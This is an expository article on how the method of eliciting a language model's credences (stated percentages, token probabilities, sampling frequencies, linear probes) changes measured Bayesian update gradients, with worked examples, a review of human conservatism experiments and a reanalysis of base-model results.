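# How the way of eliciting a language model's credences changes measurements of its belief updating

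## What a belief update is and four ways to read one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. People now use these models to forecast events, interpret experiments and advise on decisions, and in all of these uses the model's answer should change by the right amount when new information arrives. Some researchers find that models change their answers too little in response to evidence, and others find that they change them too much. These findings differ partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because of how belief is measured. Researchers can't observe a model's degree of belief directly, so they have to get a number out of the model, and different ways of getting it can give different numbers.

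### Bayes' rule as addition

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, note that researchers now routinely attribute credences to language models. A belief update is the change from the prior (the credence before a piece of evidence arrives) to the posterior (the credence afterwards).

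Bag A holds 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, and bag B holds 10 red and 90 blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a bag and draws one ball from it, which is red. Before the draw, an onlooker's confidence in the hypothesis that the bag is A should be 50%, which is the prior. The probability of drawing a red ball is 0.9 from bag A and 0.1 from bag B, so the evidence is nine times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. This factor of 9 is the likelihood ratio. In 100 rounds, about 45 will produce a red ball from bag A and about 5 will produce one from bag B. The bag is therefore A in about 45 of the 50 rounds with a red ball, so the correct posterior is 90%.

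Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line if one works with odds, p/(1−p), instead of probabilities: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Here that is 1 × 9 = 9, or nine to one, which is 90%. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

2.20 = 0 + 2.20

The log-odds scale matters because equally strong pieces of evidence should shift the log-odds by equal amounts. Suppose the onlooker puts the ball back, draws again from the same bag and gets a second red ball. The log-odds rise by another 2.20, to 4.39, which is a credence of 98.8%. The first ball moved the credence by 40 percentage points and the second by fewer than 9, although both were equally strong evidence. Measuring in percentage points would wrongly make the second reaction look weaker than the first.

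Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measure updating on this scale. The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the model's posterior log-odds minus its prior log-odds. The update gradient is the slope of a line fitted to observed updates plotted against expected ones, across many pieces of evidence of varying strength. Exact Bayesian updating gives a gradient of 1. A gradient below 1 means the model under-updates, and a gradient above 1 means it over-updates. A model that goes from 50% to 75% on the red ball has moved 1.10 in log-odds when it should have moved 2.20. If it also moves half as far as it should on all other evidence, its gradient is 0.5. A model that goes from 50% to 98.8% on the same ball has moved twice as far as it should, and doing the same on all other evidence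 would give it a gradient of 2.

Imran and colleagues also compute the correlation between observed and expected updates, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). A high BCC does not rule out under-updating, because correlation does not measure how large the observed updates are relative to the expected ones. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would have a perfect BCC of 1 and a gradient of 0.5.

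Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) set a looser requirement in *From Evidence to Belief*. They use the principle from Bayesian epistemology that evidence confirms a hypothesis exactly when credence in the hypothesis is higher with the evidence than without it. A model that went from 50% to 51% on the red ball would satisfy this principle with an update gradient of about 0.02.

### The four read-outs

A read-out is a procedure that turns something a model writes or computes into a number, which the researcher treats as the model's credence. To measure an update, the researcher runs the read-out twice, once without the evidence and once with it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) makes the two requests in separate calls to the model, and Imran and colleagues also use separate instances. In a single conversation, the first answer would become part of the text from which the model computes the second.

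**Verbalized probability.** The researcher describes the bags, says that the ball is red, and asks the model to reply with only the probability that it came from bag A, as a percentage. The model writes "90%", and a program extracts the number and divides it by 100. To get the prior, the researcher uses the same prompt without the sentence about the red ball. This method uses only the text of the reply, so it works on any model with a chat window.

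A model's stated probabilities can be hard to parse. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, requested probabilities in a fixed data format and sometimes got fractions such as 4/6 instead of decimals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked every model 16 questions about each case and kept only the cases where all 16 replies were readable. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, that left 63% of the cases in one of their three domains. The probabilities may also be inconsistent with each other. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of an agent with a credence of 0.6 in one outcome and 0.5 in the only alternative. This agent would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns 1 whichever outcome occurs.

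Here the researcher gets the content of a report. The model can write "90%" without any quantity inside the network being equal to 0.9. Keeling and Street add that the report is normally one random draw among several the model could have produced, so a second run might give 85%. In its basic version, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) removes this randomness by setting the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution from which the software draws each token, to zero. At that setting, the software always takes the most probable token.

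**Token-level probability.** Now the prompt ends with "Did the ball come from bag A? Answer Yes or No." The researcher does not wait for a reply and reads the model's probabilities for the next token directly. Say the model gives "Yes" 0.72 and "No" 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over everything else in the vocabulary. The usual step is to normalize:

credence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90

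A more careful version adds up the probabilities of all the variants of each answer ("yes", "sure", "absolutely") before dividing. The leftover 0.20 does not affect the log-odds, which depend only on the ratio of the "Yes" probability to the "No" probability. The researcher needs the model's weights or a provider that releases token probabilities.

Taken literally, the unnormalized 0.72 is the probability that the next token is "Yes", and the 0.90 is the same probability given that the next token is one of the two answers. Keeling and Street object that this number is the probability of a token, whereas a credence is in a proposition, and that there is no convincing rule for converting one into the other. Some of the leftover probability may go to "probably" or "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition, and it is hard to see how to combine a 12% chance of "probably" with a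 70% chance of "Yes". The number can also change when the researcher rephrases the question without changing its meaning.

**Sampling frequency** is the share of "Yes" replies when the researcher asks the same Yes-or-No question repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation. If 90 of 100 replies are "Yes", the credence is 0.90, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This number estimates the probability that a response will be "Yes". The method needs only the text of the replies, but it takes 100 calls instead of one, and the researcher should control the temperature and any rule that excludes improbable tokens from sampling.

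For one-token replies sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, the share of "Yes" approaches the model's probability for that token before any normalization, which is 0.72 in the example above. The two read-outs differ once the model reasons in writing before it answers, because each sample then follows its own line of reasoning and the frequency averages over all of them. Atwell and colleagues also try a hybrid that needs only one reply, in which they ask the model how many times out of ten it would affirm the statement. Under the definitions here, that is a verbalized probability, because nobody samples the ten answers.

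**Linear probe.** As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that takes only these numbers as input, not the prompt. For the bags, the researcher would write out several thousand games with varying draws, run each through the language model, save the activations at the last token of the prompt, and label each game with the bag that was in use. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels as closely as possible and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then applies the probe to games not used in training, with and without the red ball. Sobotka and colleagues use this method on matrix games, in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. They collected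 4,000 games, trained on 65% of them, used 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining 20%.

This read-out requires a model with open weights, because commercial providers do not release activations. It also requires labels, so the researcher must know the true answer to the question in many cases. The probe outputs an estimate of the probability of a label given the activations. Among training games with a single red ball, the label is A about 90% of the time, so a probe can learn to output 0.9 from activations that encode little more than that the ball was red.

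Papers do not name these procedures consistently. Sobotka and colleagues measure what they call "verbal" beliefs, but when the hidden variable takes one of a few set values, such as an opponent's card, the verbal belief is a normalized token-level probability. The model writes out the numbers only when the target is itself a distribution.

### Which of these is the belief?

The field has no agreed definition of belief that would single out one of the four numbers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) complain that research groups are building measuring techniques without a shared account of what they are measuring. Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute credences to models mostly mean it literally, as a claim about mental states that help explain behaviour. They find it plausible that models have such states but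 consider the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the standard techniques might miss these states even if they exist.

One way to read a belief update is to consider only the model's outputs. Atwell and colleagues, who study sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with their users), use "belief" to mean an elicited probability, which they call a "behavioral commitment". If a model gives 0.7 and then 0.95 after hearing only the user's opinion, the shift is real at the level that affects the user, whatever happened inside the network. This reading is practical because people who rely on a model for advice act on what it writes. But a model might imitate what a well-calibrated person would write while its own processing relies on something else. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for this by separating the elicited probability from the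 subjective belief that guides action. If a rational agent's actions carry information about the true state that its stated probability lacks, the agent knows more than it has stated.

Herrmann and Levinstein would instead measure a model's credences from its internal activations. Economists get honest credences out of people by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter every activation in an open model, which they cannot do with a human brain. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate of a hidden variable that a linear probe recovers from the activations just before the model chooses an action. They argue that the later parts of the network also begin by applying linear maps to those activations, so the network could extract whatever a linear probe finds.

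A representation can be accessible without being used, and Sobotka and colleagues state explicitly that their definition does not presuppose use. Herrmann and Levinstein set a stricter standard, under which a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subject matters and used by the model in producing its output. Each of these is a matter of degree. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a network can store information about the world in a state that is not a belief, because truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs in particular. Keeling and Street similarly suggest that a probe could predict which statements are true if the activations encoded the model's desires and those desires happened to correlate with the truth.

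Other authors fall between these positions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the model's output distribution as direct access to its internal belief state, which would make token-level probabilities the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder infer a single hidden variable from a model's answers to many differently worded questions and decisions, and count the model as having a belief to the extent that this variable predicts the rest of its behaviour.

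Whether a model seems to update correctly can depend on how belief is defined. Suppose that in response to the red ball, a model's verbalized probability goes from 50% to 75%, while a probe on its activations goes from 50% to 90%. Someone who takes outputs as commitments will conclude that the model under-updates, with a gradient of 0.5, while someone who takes decodable activations as beliefs will conclude that it updated correctly but reported the result badly.

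### Where the correct posterior comes from

Under-updating and over-updating are departures from a reference posterior, the posterior that a study treats as correct. In the bags example, the reference can be calculated with arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues point out that the reference is exact whenever the researcher specifies the whole process that generates the evidence, as with tosses of a biased coin. For their own test environment, they made up classes of protein and the probabilities of every measurement. But such tasks look little like the questions people bring to a model.

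For questions about the real world, researchers can compare a model's updates with human judgments. Jhang describes an earlier study, EvolveCast, that compares a model's forecasts before and after a news item with the community's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, at the same two times. A gradient below 1 would then mean that the model moved less than the crowd, which may itself update too slowly or too hastily. Jhang uses a dataset in which people marked whether a sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis, but not by how much, so moves from 50% to 60% and from 50% to 99% fit the label "strengthens" equally well. For this reason, Jhang does not claim that models under-update or over-update.

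The remaining source is the model. Atwell and colleagues ask it for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. They combine these with Bayes' rule and compare the result with the posterior the model states. This works for moral or cultural questions that have no known answer, but it tests consistency, not correctness. For example, a model might misjudge the bags and give a red ball a probability of 0.75 from bag A and 0.25 from bag B. Its own likelihood ratio is then 3, and its reference posterior is 75%. If it states 75%, it has a gradient of 1 and is perfectly Bayesian by this standard, but the same answer has a gradient of 0.5 when measured against the real contents of the bags.

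A single study can mix these sources. Sobotka and colleagues know each type of opponent's strategy in their matrix games, so they can compute the likelihood ratio exactly. Their poker opponents are language models with no fixed strategy, so they take the likelihoods from the probabilities that the opposing model assigns to its possible actions for each card it might hold. A gradient of 0.5 would be a shortfall against known probabilities in the matrix games, but against another model's estimate in poker.

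## How a read-out can change the measured size of an update

The measured size of an update depends on the read-out, even when everyone accepts the reference posterior. Suppose a model has a definite credence that follows Bayes' rule exactly, so the single red ball from the earlier example moves it from 50% to 90%. A read-out that distorts this credence can still give an update gradient well below or above 1. The examples below calculate how large each distortion would be under stated conditions. They are not experimental results and don't show how often the distortions occur in real models.

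### Compression and offsets

The simplest distortion is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

reported log-odds = a + b × true log-odds

The offset a is a constant lean towards one answer, and the factor b stretches or compresses the rest. Psychologists use the same equation to describe how people judge probabilities. According to *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, people typically overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and a line with these two parameters fits this pattern well. *Dissecting Bayes* uses an equivalent form in which one probability stays the same and, if b is between 0 and 1, all the others move towards it.

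An update is the difference between two reports:

(a + b × posterior log-odds) − (a + b × prior log-odds) = b × true update

The offset cancels out of the update, but the factor b remains. With b = 0.5 and no offset, the model reports 50% before the red ball and 75% after it. With b = 0.5 and an offset of 0.5, it reports 62% and then 83%. In both cases the update is 1.10 in log odds and the measured gradient is 0.5. A model that updated only half as much as it should, and reported its credence without distortion, would also have a measured gradient of 0.5. More updating data of the same kind can't separate these two explanations, because the measured gradient is the product of b and the model's own gradient. To separate them, the researcher needs a question for which the model's credence is already known. For example, the researcher could tell the model that 90% of the balls in a bag are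 red and ask for the probability that the next ball is red, though the model might answer correctly just by copying the number from the prompt.

The offset cancels only if it is the same before and after the evidence. Suppose a longer prompt makes a model slightly more likely to answer "Yes", which adds 0.5 to the posterior log-odds and nothing to the prior. The model then appears to update by 2.70 on the red ball instead of 2.20, a gradient of 1.23. Pairing evidence for a hypothesis with evidence against it helps, because the extra 0.5 increases one update and reduces the other. Jhang's data include one strengthening and one weakening sentence for each hypothesis, and Jhang averages the movement in the two expected directions, which also removes the prior from the result.

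### Temperature and truncation

Before sampling, the software divides each token's score by the temperature T, then exponentiates and normalizes the results to get probabilities. The normalizing constant cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so for a one-token answer, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T.

Suppose a model's token-level probability goes from 50% to 85% after the red ball. The posterior log-odds are 1.73 and the gradient is 0.79, so the model under-updates by this measure. Another researcher estimates the same model's credence by sampling repeated replies to the same prompts at a temperature of 0.7. The prior is still 50%, because its log-odds are zero at any temperature, but about 92% of the replies after the red ball are "Yes". The posterior log-odds are now 2.48 and the gradient is 1.13, so the model over-updates by this measure. Imran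 and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 1, the temperature at which developers typically train them.

Many sampling programs also discard improbable tokens. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 90% and discards the rest. If the software applies the temperature of 0.7 first, "Yes" reaches this threshold alone and "No" is discarded. Every reply is then "Yes", so a credence of 85% is measured as 100%, which has infinite log-odds. The 50% prior stays at 50% because neither answer reaches the threshold alone.

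Dividing by T gives the right result only if the answer is the first thing the model writes. Suppose the model first follows one of three lines of reasoning, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The 40% line always ends in "No" and the others always end in "Yes", so 60% of the replies are "Yes" at temperature 1. If the lines diverge at a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares their probabilities before normalizing, and the share of "Yes" falls to 53%. The formula for one-token answers gives a rise to 69% instead. At temperature zero the model always takes the 40% line, so it always answers "No".

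### Caps, rounding and small samples

Verbalized probabilities can hit a ceiling. Suppose the evidence justifies 99% but a model never writes anything above 95%. From a prior of 50%, its log-odds should rise by 4.60 but rise by only 2.94, which is a gradient of 0.64. If a single red ball justifies 90%, the same model could still state 90% and get a gradient of 1. A researcher can tell a ceiling from compression by varying the strength of the evidence, because a ceiling causes under-updating only when the evidence is strong, while compression causes it at every strength.

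If a model has stated a prior of 100%, Jhang notes, strengthening information cannot raise it, so the researcher cannot tell whether the information had any influence. This is a practical worry because Xiong and colleagues, whom Jhang cites, found that the confidence models state is mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of 5.

Rounding to multiples of 5 distorts measured updates only slightly near 50%, but much more near 0% and 100%. A model whose credence rises from 90% to 92% will state 90% both times and appear not to have updated. If its credence then rises from 92% to 93%, its stated credence will jump from 90% to 95%, which is about five times the true update in log-odds. A credence of 98% rounds to 100%, which has infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to substitute a lower figure. If an exactly Bayesian model moves from 50% to 98%, substituting 99% gives a gradient of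 1.18 and substituting 99.9% gives 1.77, so the model appears to over-update by an amount that depends on the researcher's choice.

Sampling frequencies are also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model would answer "Yes" 99% of the time, there is a 90% chance that ten samples will all be "Yes" (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904). Ten out of ten again means infinite log-odds. A common remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to both counts. Adding 0.5 to each gives 10.5 against 0.5, or 95%, and adding 1 to each gives 11 against 1, or 92%. From a prior of 50%, the gradients are 0.66 and 0.52, although the model's own credence moved as it should have. With ten samples, 95% and 92% are the highest estimates these two methods can give, however extreme the model's credence. With 100 samples and 0.5 added to each count, the maximum would be 99.5%.

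### Averages and percentage points

A researcher who asks the same question several times has to combine the answers. Suppose a model says 50% both times before the red ball, then 99% one time and 75% the other after it. The average of the two posteriors is 87%, or 1.90 in log-odds, which gives a gradient of 0.87 and counts as under-updating. If the researcher instead converts each reply to log-odds before averaging, the result is 2.85, which gives a gradient of 1.30 and counts as over-updating.

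The rules give different results because log-odds rise increasingly steeply as the probability approaches 100%. Going from 75% to 87% adds 0.80 to the log-odds, while going another 12 points, from 87% to 99%, adds 2.69. Averaging log-odds makes sense if the replies' log-odds scatter evenly around one underlying credence, whereas a researcher who wants the chance of a "Yes" across many different lines of reasoning should average probabilities. Jhang measures how several ways of combining estimates affect real models' answers.

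Percentage points and log-odds can rank two updates differently. A move from 50% to 70% is 20 points and 0.85 in log-odds, while a move from 90% to 99% is only 9 points but 2.40 in log-odds. The choice of scale cannot change whether a single update counts as too small or too large, because a posterior that falls short of the reference in percentage points also falls short of it in log-odds. But it can change whether a set of updates counts as too small or too large in total. Suppose one model made both moves, each in response to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The reference posteriors are 80% and 97.3%, so the model should have moved 37.3 points in total but moved 29, which looks like under-updating. In log-odds, it should have moved 2.77 in total but moved 3.25, which looks like over-updating.

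### Shrinkage in linear probes

A linear probe computes log-odds as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The constant cancels when one measurement is subtracted from another, as the offset a does, so the measured update is the weighted sum of the changes in the activations. Shrinking all the weights by the same proportion therefore shrinks every measured update by that proportion.

A layer produces thousands of activations, and a probe trained on limited data can fit accidental patterns in them. Researchers therefore regularize the probe by penalizing large weights, which can also shrink the measured update. If the penalty makes every weight 30% smaller, a gradient of 1 becomes 0.7. Without the penalty, a probe can make a model seem to over-update. If some combination of activations separates the training examples perfectly, further training keeps enlarging the weights and pushes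 the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1.

Noise in the activations also shrinks log-odds, even with the best possible probe. For example, an activation x might follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of +1 in games with bag A and −1 in games with bag B. If the bags are equally common, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of 2x for bag A. If differences in prompt wording add another 1 to the variance, the correct log-odds become x, and their average in games with bag A falls from 2 to 1. A probe trained on the noisy activation would be well calibrated, meaning that bag A was in use in about 73% of the games to which it gives 73%. But it would show, on average, only half the update that a probe trained on the noise-free activation would. Later layers of the network might be able to remove the noise using other activations, in which case the probe understates the information the model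 can use.

Poor calibration is a reason to distrust a probe's gradient, although even a well-calibrated probe may not have recovered the full update. One way to fix an overconfident probe is to divide its log-odds by a constant chosen on separate data. This divides the gradient by the same constant, so a constant of 2 turns a gradient of 1.2 into 0.6. The calibration check should cover prompts with and without the evidence, because a probe can be calibrated on one kind and not on the other.

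The mix of labels in the training data can also change the measured update. If bag A was used in 75% of the training games, the probe's constant will include ln(3), or 1.10. This term cancels if the researcher uses the same probe for the prior and the posterior. If the researcher trains two probes and only the data for the posterior have this imbalance, every measured update shifts towards bag A by 1.10, half the size of the correct update for a red ball.

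### Errors in the expected update

A gradient also depends on the expected updates, and researchers sometimes have to estimate these. Errors in the estimates flatten the fitted line, because they spread the points out sideways without making them any higher. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to the other noise in the data, then

fitted gradient = true gradient × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true expected updates and E is the variance of the errors. With a standard deviation of 2 for the true values and 1 for the errors, the factor is 4/5, so an exactly Bayesian model would get a gradient of 0.8. This effect, called attenuation, is a concern for Imran and colleagues' measurements, because they compute expected updates from the probabilities that the model itself gives to a particular sentence of evidence. Those probabilities can depend on how someone phrased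 the sentence as well as on what it means.

The correlation limits how far attenuation could have lowered the fitted gradient. In the extreme case, where all the scatter around the line comes from errors in the expected updates, the true gradient equals the fitted gradient divided by the square of the correlation. With a fitted gradient of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.8, the true gradient would be 0.625, which is still under-updating.

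Random errors in the observed updates matter less, because they scatter the points vertically, which lowers the BCC but does not bias the gradient. Errors in the measured prior can cause bias, however, if a researcher predicts the posterior from the likelihood ratio and the prior together, as economists often do with human subjects, because the errors then affect one of the predictors. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a handbook chapter on human judgment, reports that only two studies are known to have corrected for this, and that the correction made little difference to their results.

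### The response scale in studies of people

Psychologists faced the same measurement problem in the 1960s. They drew poker chips from bags of known composition, asked people which bag the chips came from, and found that people revised their probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, which they called conservatism. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* finds a slope of 0.20 between people's log-odds and the correct ones across 147 problems from 14 papers, or 0.38 when only experiments with financial incentives are included.

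One suspected cause of under-updating was the probability scale, which stops at 100%, whereas odds have no upper limit. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, reported a test of this idea, run with Mary Ann Swain on 15 students. Five expressed probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, five stated odds aloud, and five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The bags held 70% chips of one colour and 30% of the other. Individual slopes in the washer group ranged from 0.15 to 0.31. The group slope was 0.31 for spoken odds and 0.35 for the logarithmic scale. Using odds reduced the shortfall, but all 15 students still under-updated. Individual slopes in the two odds groups ranged from about 0.17 to 0.76, so groups of five give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

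Asking for odds also led to an error specific to that format. In a second session with 60–40 bags, seven of the ten people in the odds groups gave the ratio of red to blue chips drawn so far instead of the odds on which bag the chips came from. Swain and Edwards left these data out of the analysis.

In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) compared response scales and found that people came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. *Odds Versus Probabilities for Categorical Events*, which did not involve updating, found that 50 people gave more extreme answers in odds than in probabilities, but the difference was small. Most of it arose because the first two points on the odds scale were 1:1 and 2:1, so someone with a credence of 60% had to choose between 50% and 67%.

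Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, argued that much of the conservatism might come from how people respond rather than how they process evidence. In the first experiment, 26 students saw a series of heights and gave the odds that they came from men or women. Their odds were close to correct up to about 10 to 1 and then flattened out. After one series of seven heights that justified odds of more than six million to 1, the median answer was about 45 to 1. A single very informative height also produced an answer that was too cautious, while several weak ones together did not, so the difficulty was not in combining evidence. Du Charme also placed the same height at different points in a series. The likelihood ratio implied by people's revisions was on average 1.47 times as large when the prior odds were low as when they were already high, whereas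 uniform compression would have given the same ratio in both cases.

A fixed reluctance to state large numbers does not explain all of the results, though. When Du Charme set the prior odds at 100:1, people revised almost correctly up to nearly 1,000:1, so the range in which they did well moved with the starting point. Du Charme tentatively concluded that people resist moving too far from whatever odds the experimenter gives them, but conceded that they might instead be able to absorb only a limited amount of evidence. Another possible explanation is that people misjudge the evidence and then report their conclusions faithfully. A 1968 experiment by Peterson, Du Charme and Edwards, described in the handbook chapter, suggests this. In it, 24 students estimated how probable various samples were under each hypothesis. Their estimates implied likelihood ratios that were too weak, and their posteriors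 mostly matched those ratios closely. But the students gave both sets of judgments as numbers, so a shared reporting bias could have affected both.

Du Charme advised other experimenters to measure how each person uses the response scale as a basic part of any study of probability revision, before drawing conclusions about the effects of other factors.

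## Token probabilities in base models: every model appears to under-update

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. It may continue a question with more questions instead of answering, so its stated percentages are unreliable and token probabilities are the natural measure. Imran and colleagues measured token probabilities in base models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5), the largest with just under 15 billion parameters. Every model had an update gradient below 1.

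### The novelist example

The researchers had GPT-4o write test material for ten categories, such as novelists. Each category has at least five candidate answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation openings that vary in relevance. All the answers in a category have the same number of tokens, at most three, so no answer is less probable just because it is longer.

In one case the opening mentions a discussion of literary styles, the evidence is that the speaker likes reading "social observers", and the candidates include Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The researchers read three probabilities for each name, each in a separate context:

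| Quantity | Text after the opening | String whose probability they read |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | My favourite author is | Jane Austen. |
| Likelihood | My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading | social observers. |
| Posterior | I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is | Jane Austen. |

The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the text before that token, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Since nobody can list every possible author, the researchers compare two names at a time:

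expected update = ln [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = ln [P(Austen | evidence) / P(Shakespeare | evidence)] − ln [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

The ratio of the two names' probabilities gives the odds on Austen, assuming the answer is one of the two. Suppose the log-probabilities of Austen and Shakespeare are −4 and −3 before the evidence and −3.2 and −3.1 after it. The log-odds on Austen rise from −1 to −0.1, an observed update of 0.9. If "social observers" has a log-probability of −12 after Austen's name and −14 after Shakespeare's, the expected update is 2. The credence in Austen rises from 27% to 48% when it should reach 73%.

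Five names make ten pairs, so the minimum design gives 10 × 10 × 20 × 3 = 6,000 comparisons, and larger categories bring the total to 6,460. Because the ten pairs reuse the same five names, these comparisons are not all independent.

### Larger models are more coherent but still fall short

The BCC, the correlation between expected and observed updates, rises with model size. Across the tested models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count is 0.906. It also correlates significantly with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. The first four columns below come from Imran and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their figures, as the next subsection explains.

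| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update gradient | Gradient ÷ BCC² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 1.54 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.93 |
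| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 1.33 |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.85 |

In four of the five families the larger model has a gradient closer to 1, though its updates aren't always larger. A regression slope equals the correlation (here the BCC) multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so dividing the gradient by the BCC gives the spread of the observed updates relative to the expected ones. In Pythia this ratio falls from 0.67 for the small model to 0.58 for the large one. The large model's updates are smaller relative to its expected updates, and its gradient is higher only because the two are more strongly correlated. Even the largest Qwen model updates in the expected direction in only 76% of comparisons.

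### Is the shortfall in the models or in the read-out?

Imran and colleagues say that it is unclear why all the models under-update, and they leave a rigorous investigation to future work.

Uniform compression cannot explain why the models appear to under-update. If a model's token probabilities understated every log ratio by half, the expected and observed updates would both halve, because both come from the same model, and the gradient would stay the same. For the same reason, a gradient of 1 in this test would show only that the model is internally consistent.

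Errors in the expected updates are a more serious possibility, because they flatten the fitted line. The last column of the table shows the gradient in the extreme case where all the scatter comes from such errors. Eight of the ten models would still under-update, though most of them by 10 to 20% instead of more than half. The smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models might over-update. The real gradients probably lie between the two columns, since some of the scatter must come from the observed updates.

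One of the researchers' results fits this explanation. They sorted the comparisons by how improbable the evidence string was, divided them into ten equal groups and fitted a gradient to each. The gradient was lower where the evidence was less probable, and they suggest that under-updating is related to the evidence strings being much less probable than the names. Some evidence strings are as short as "subtle irony", while one has 37 words about enduring classics and their adaptations. The expected update sums the log ratios of all the words in the string, including differences that reflect phrasing and have little to do with the author. The observed update depends on the two or three tokens of a name. If each evidence token added an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total error would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 for a string of 40 tokens, against 0.3 for a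 string of two.

But long strings may also contain stronger evidence, and a model might respond less than proportionally to strong evidence, as Du Charme's subjects did. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) builds such a discount into its model of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. It assumes that the accumulated evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, whereas for an ideal Bayesian agent it grows in proportion. If it grew with the square root, for instance, 100 examples would move the log-odds only 10 times as far as the first one. To distinguish a discount from errors due to phrasing, a researcher could write each piece of evidence in many ways and average the expected updates. Averaging would remove much of the phrasing error but not a real discount.

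Sentence order matters too. The prior and the likelihood come from text that names the author first and then gives the reason, while the posterior comes from text in the opposite order. Bayes' rule relates these probabilities only if each pairing of author and reason is equally probable in both orders, which may not be true of what people write. Someone who has just named Jane Austen may pick a reason that suits her closely, while someone who starts with a general remark about social observers could go on to name almost anyone. A model that predicted such writing perfectly would have a gradient below 1.

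It is also debatable whether these probabilities are credences. The conversation has no real speaker, so there is no fact about the speaker's favourite author for the model to get right or wrong. The probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is" reflects how people complete that sentence, which depends partly on how famous she is and how readily people admit to liking her. A preference for famous names distorts the measured update only if that preference changes with the preceding sentence. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that string probabilities may not accurately reflect the beliefs that matter for action.

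It is also unclear whether a model should update as far as its own likelihoods imply. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others looked like learned heuristics. The heuristics often led to better performance on downstream tasks than exact Bayesian computation did, from which they infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. If a model's likelihood ratios are too extreme, a gradient below 1 could bring its posterior closer to the truth.

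### How a squared error reversed the effect of size

An earlier version of the same study reached the opposite conclusion about size. In it, Imran and colleagues reported that larger and more capable models assign credences that are less coherent with Bayes' theorem. They used token-level probabilities, ten categories and five model families in that version too, but summarized the updates with a different measure, the Bayesian Coherence Error (BCE):

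BCE = average of (expected update − observed update)²

A lower error is better, and an exactly Bayesian model scores zero. So does a model that assigns every token in its vocabulary the same probability. This model assigns "social observers" the same probability after either name, so its expected update is ln(1) = 0. It also assigns the two names equal probabilities, with or without the evidence, so its observed update is 0. Its error is therefore zero in every comparison, although it has learned nothing. The BCC is a correlation, so it is undefined for this model because neither update varies.

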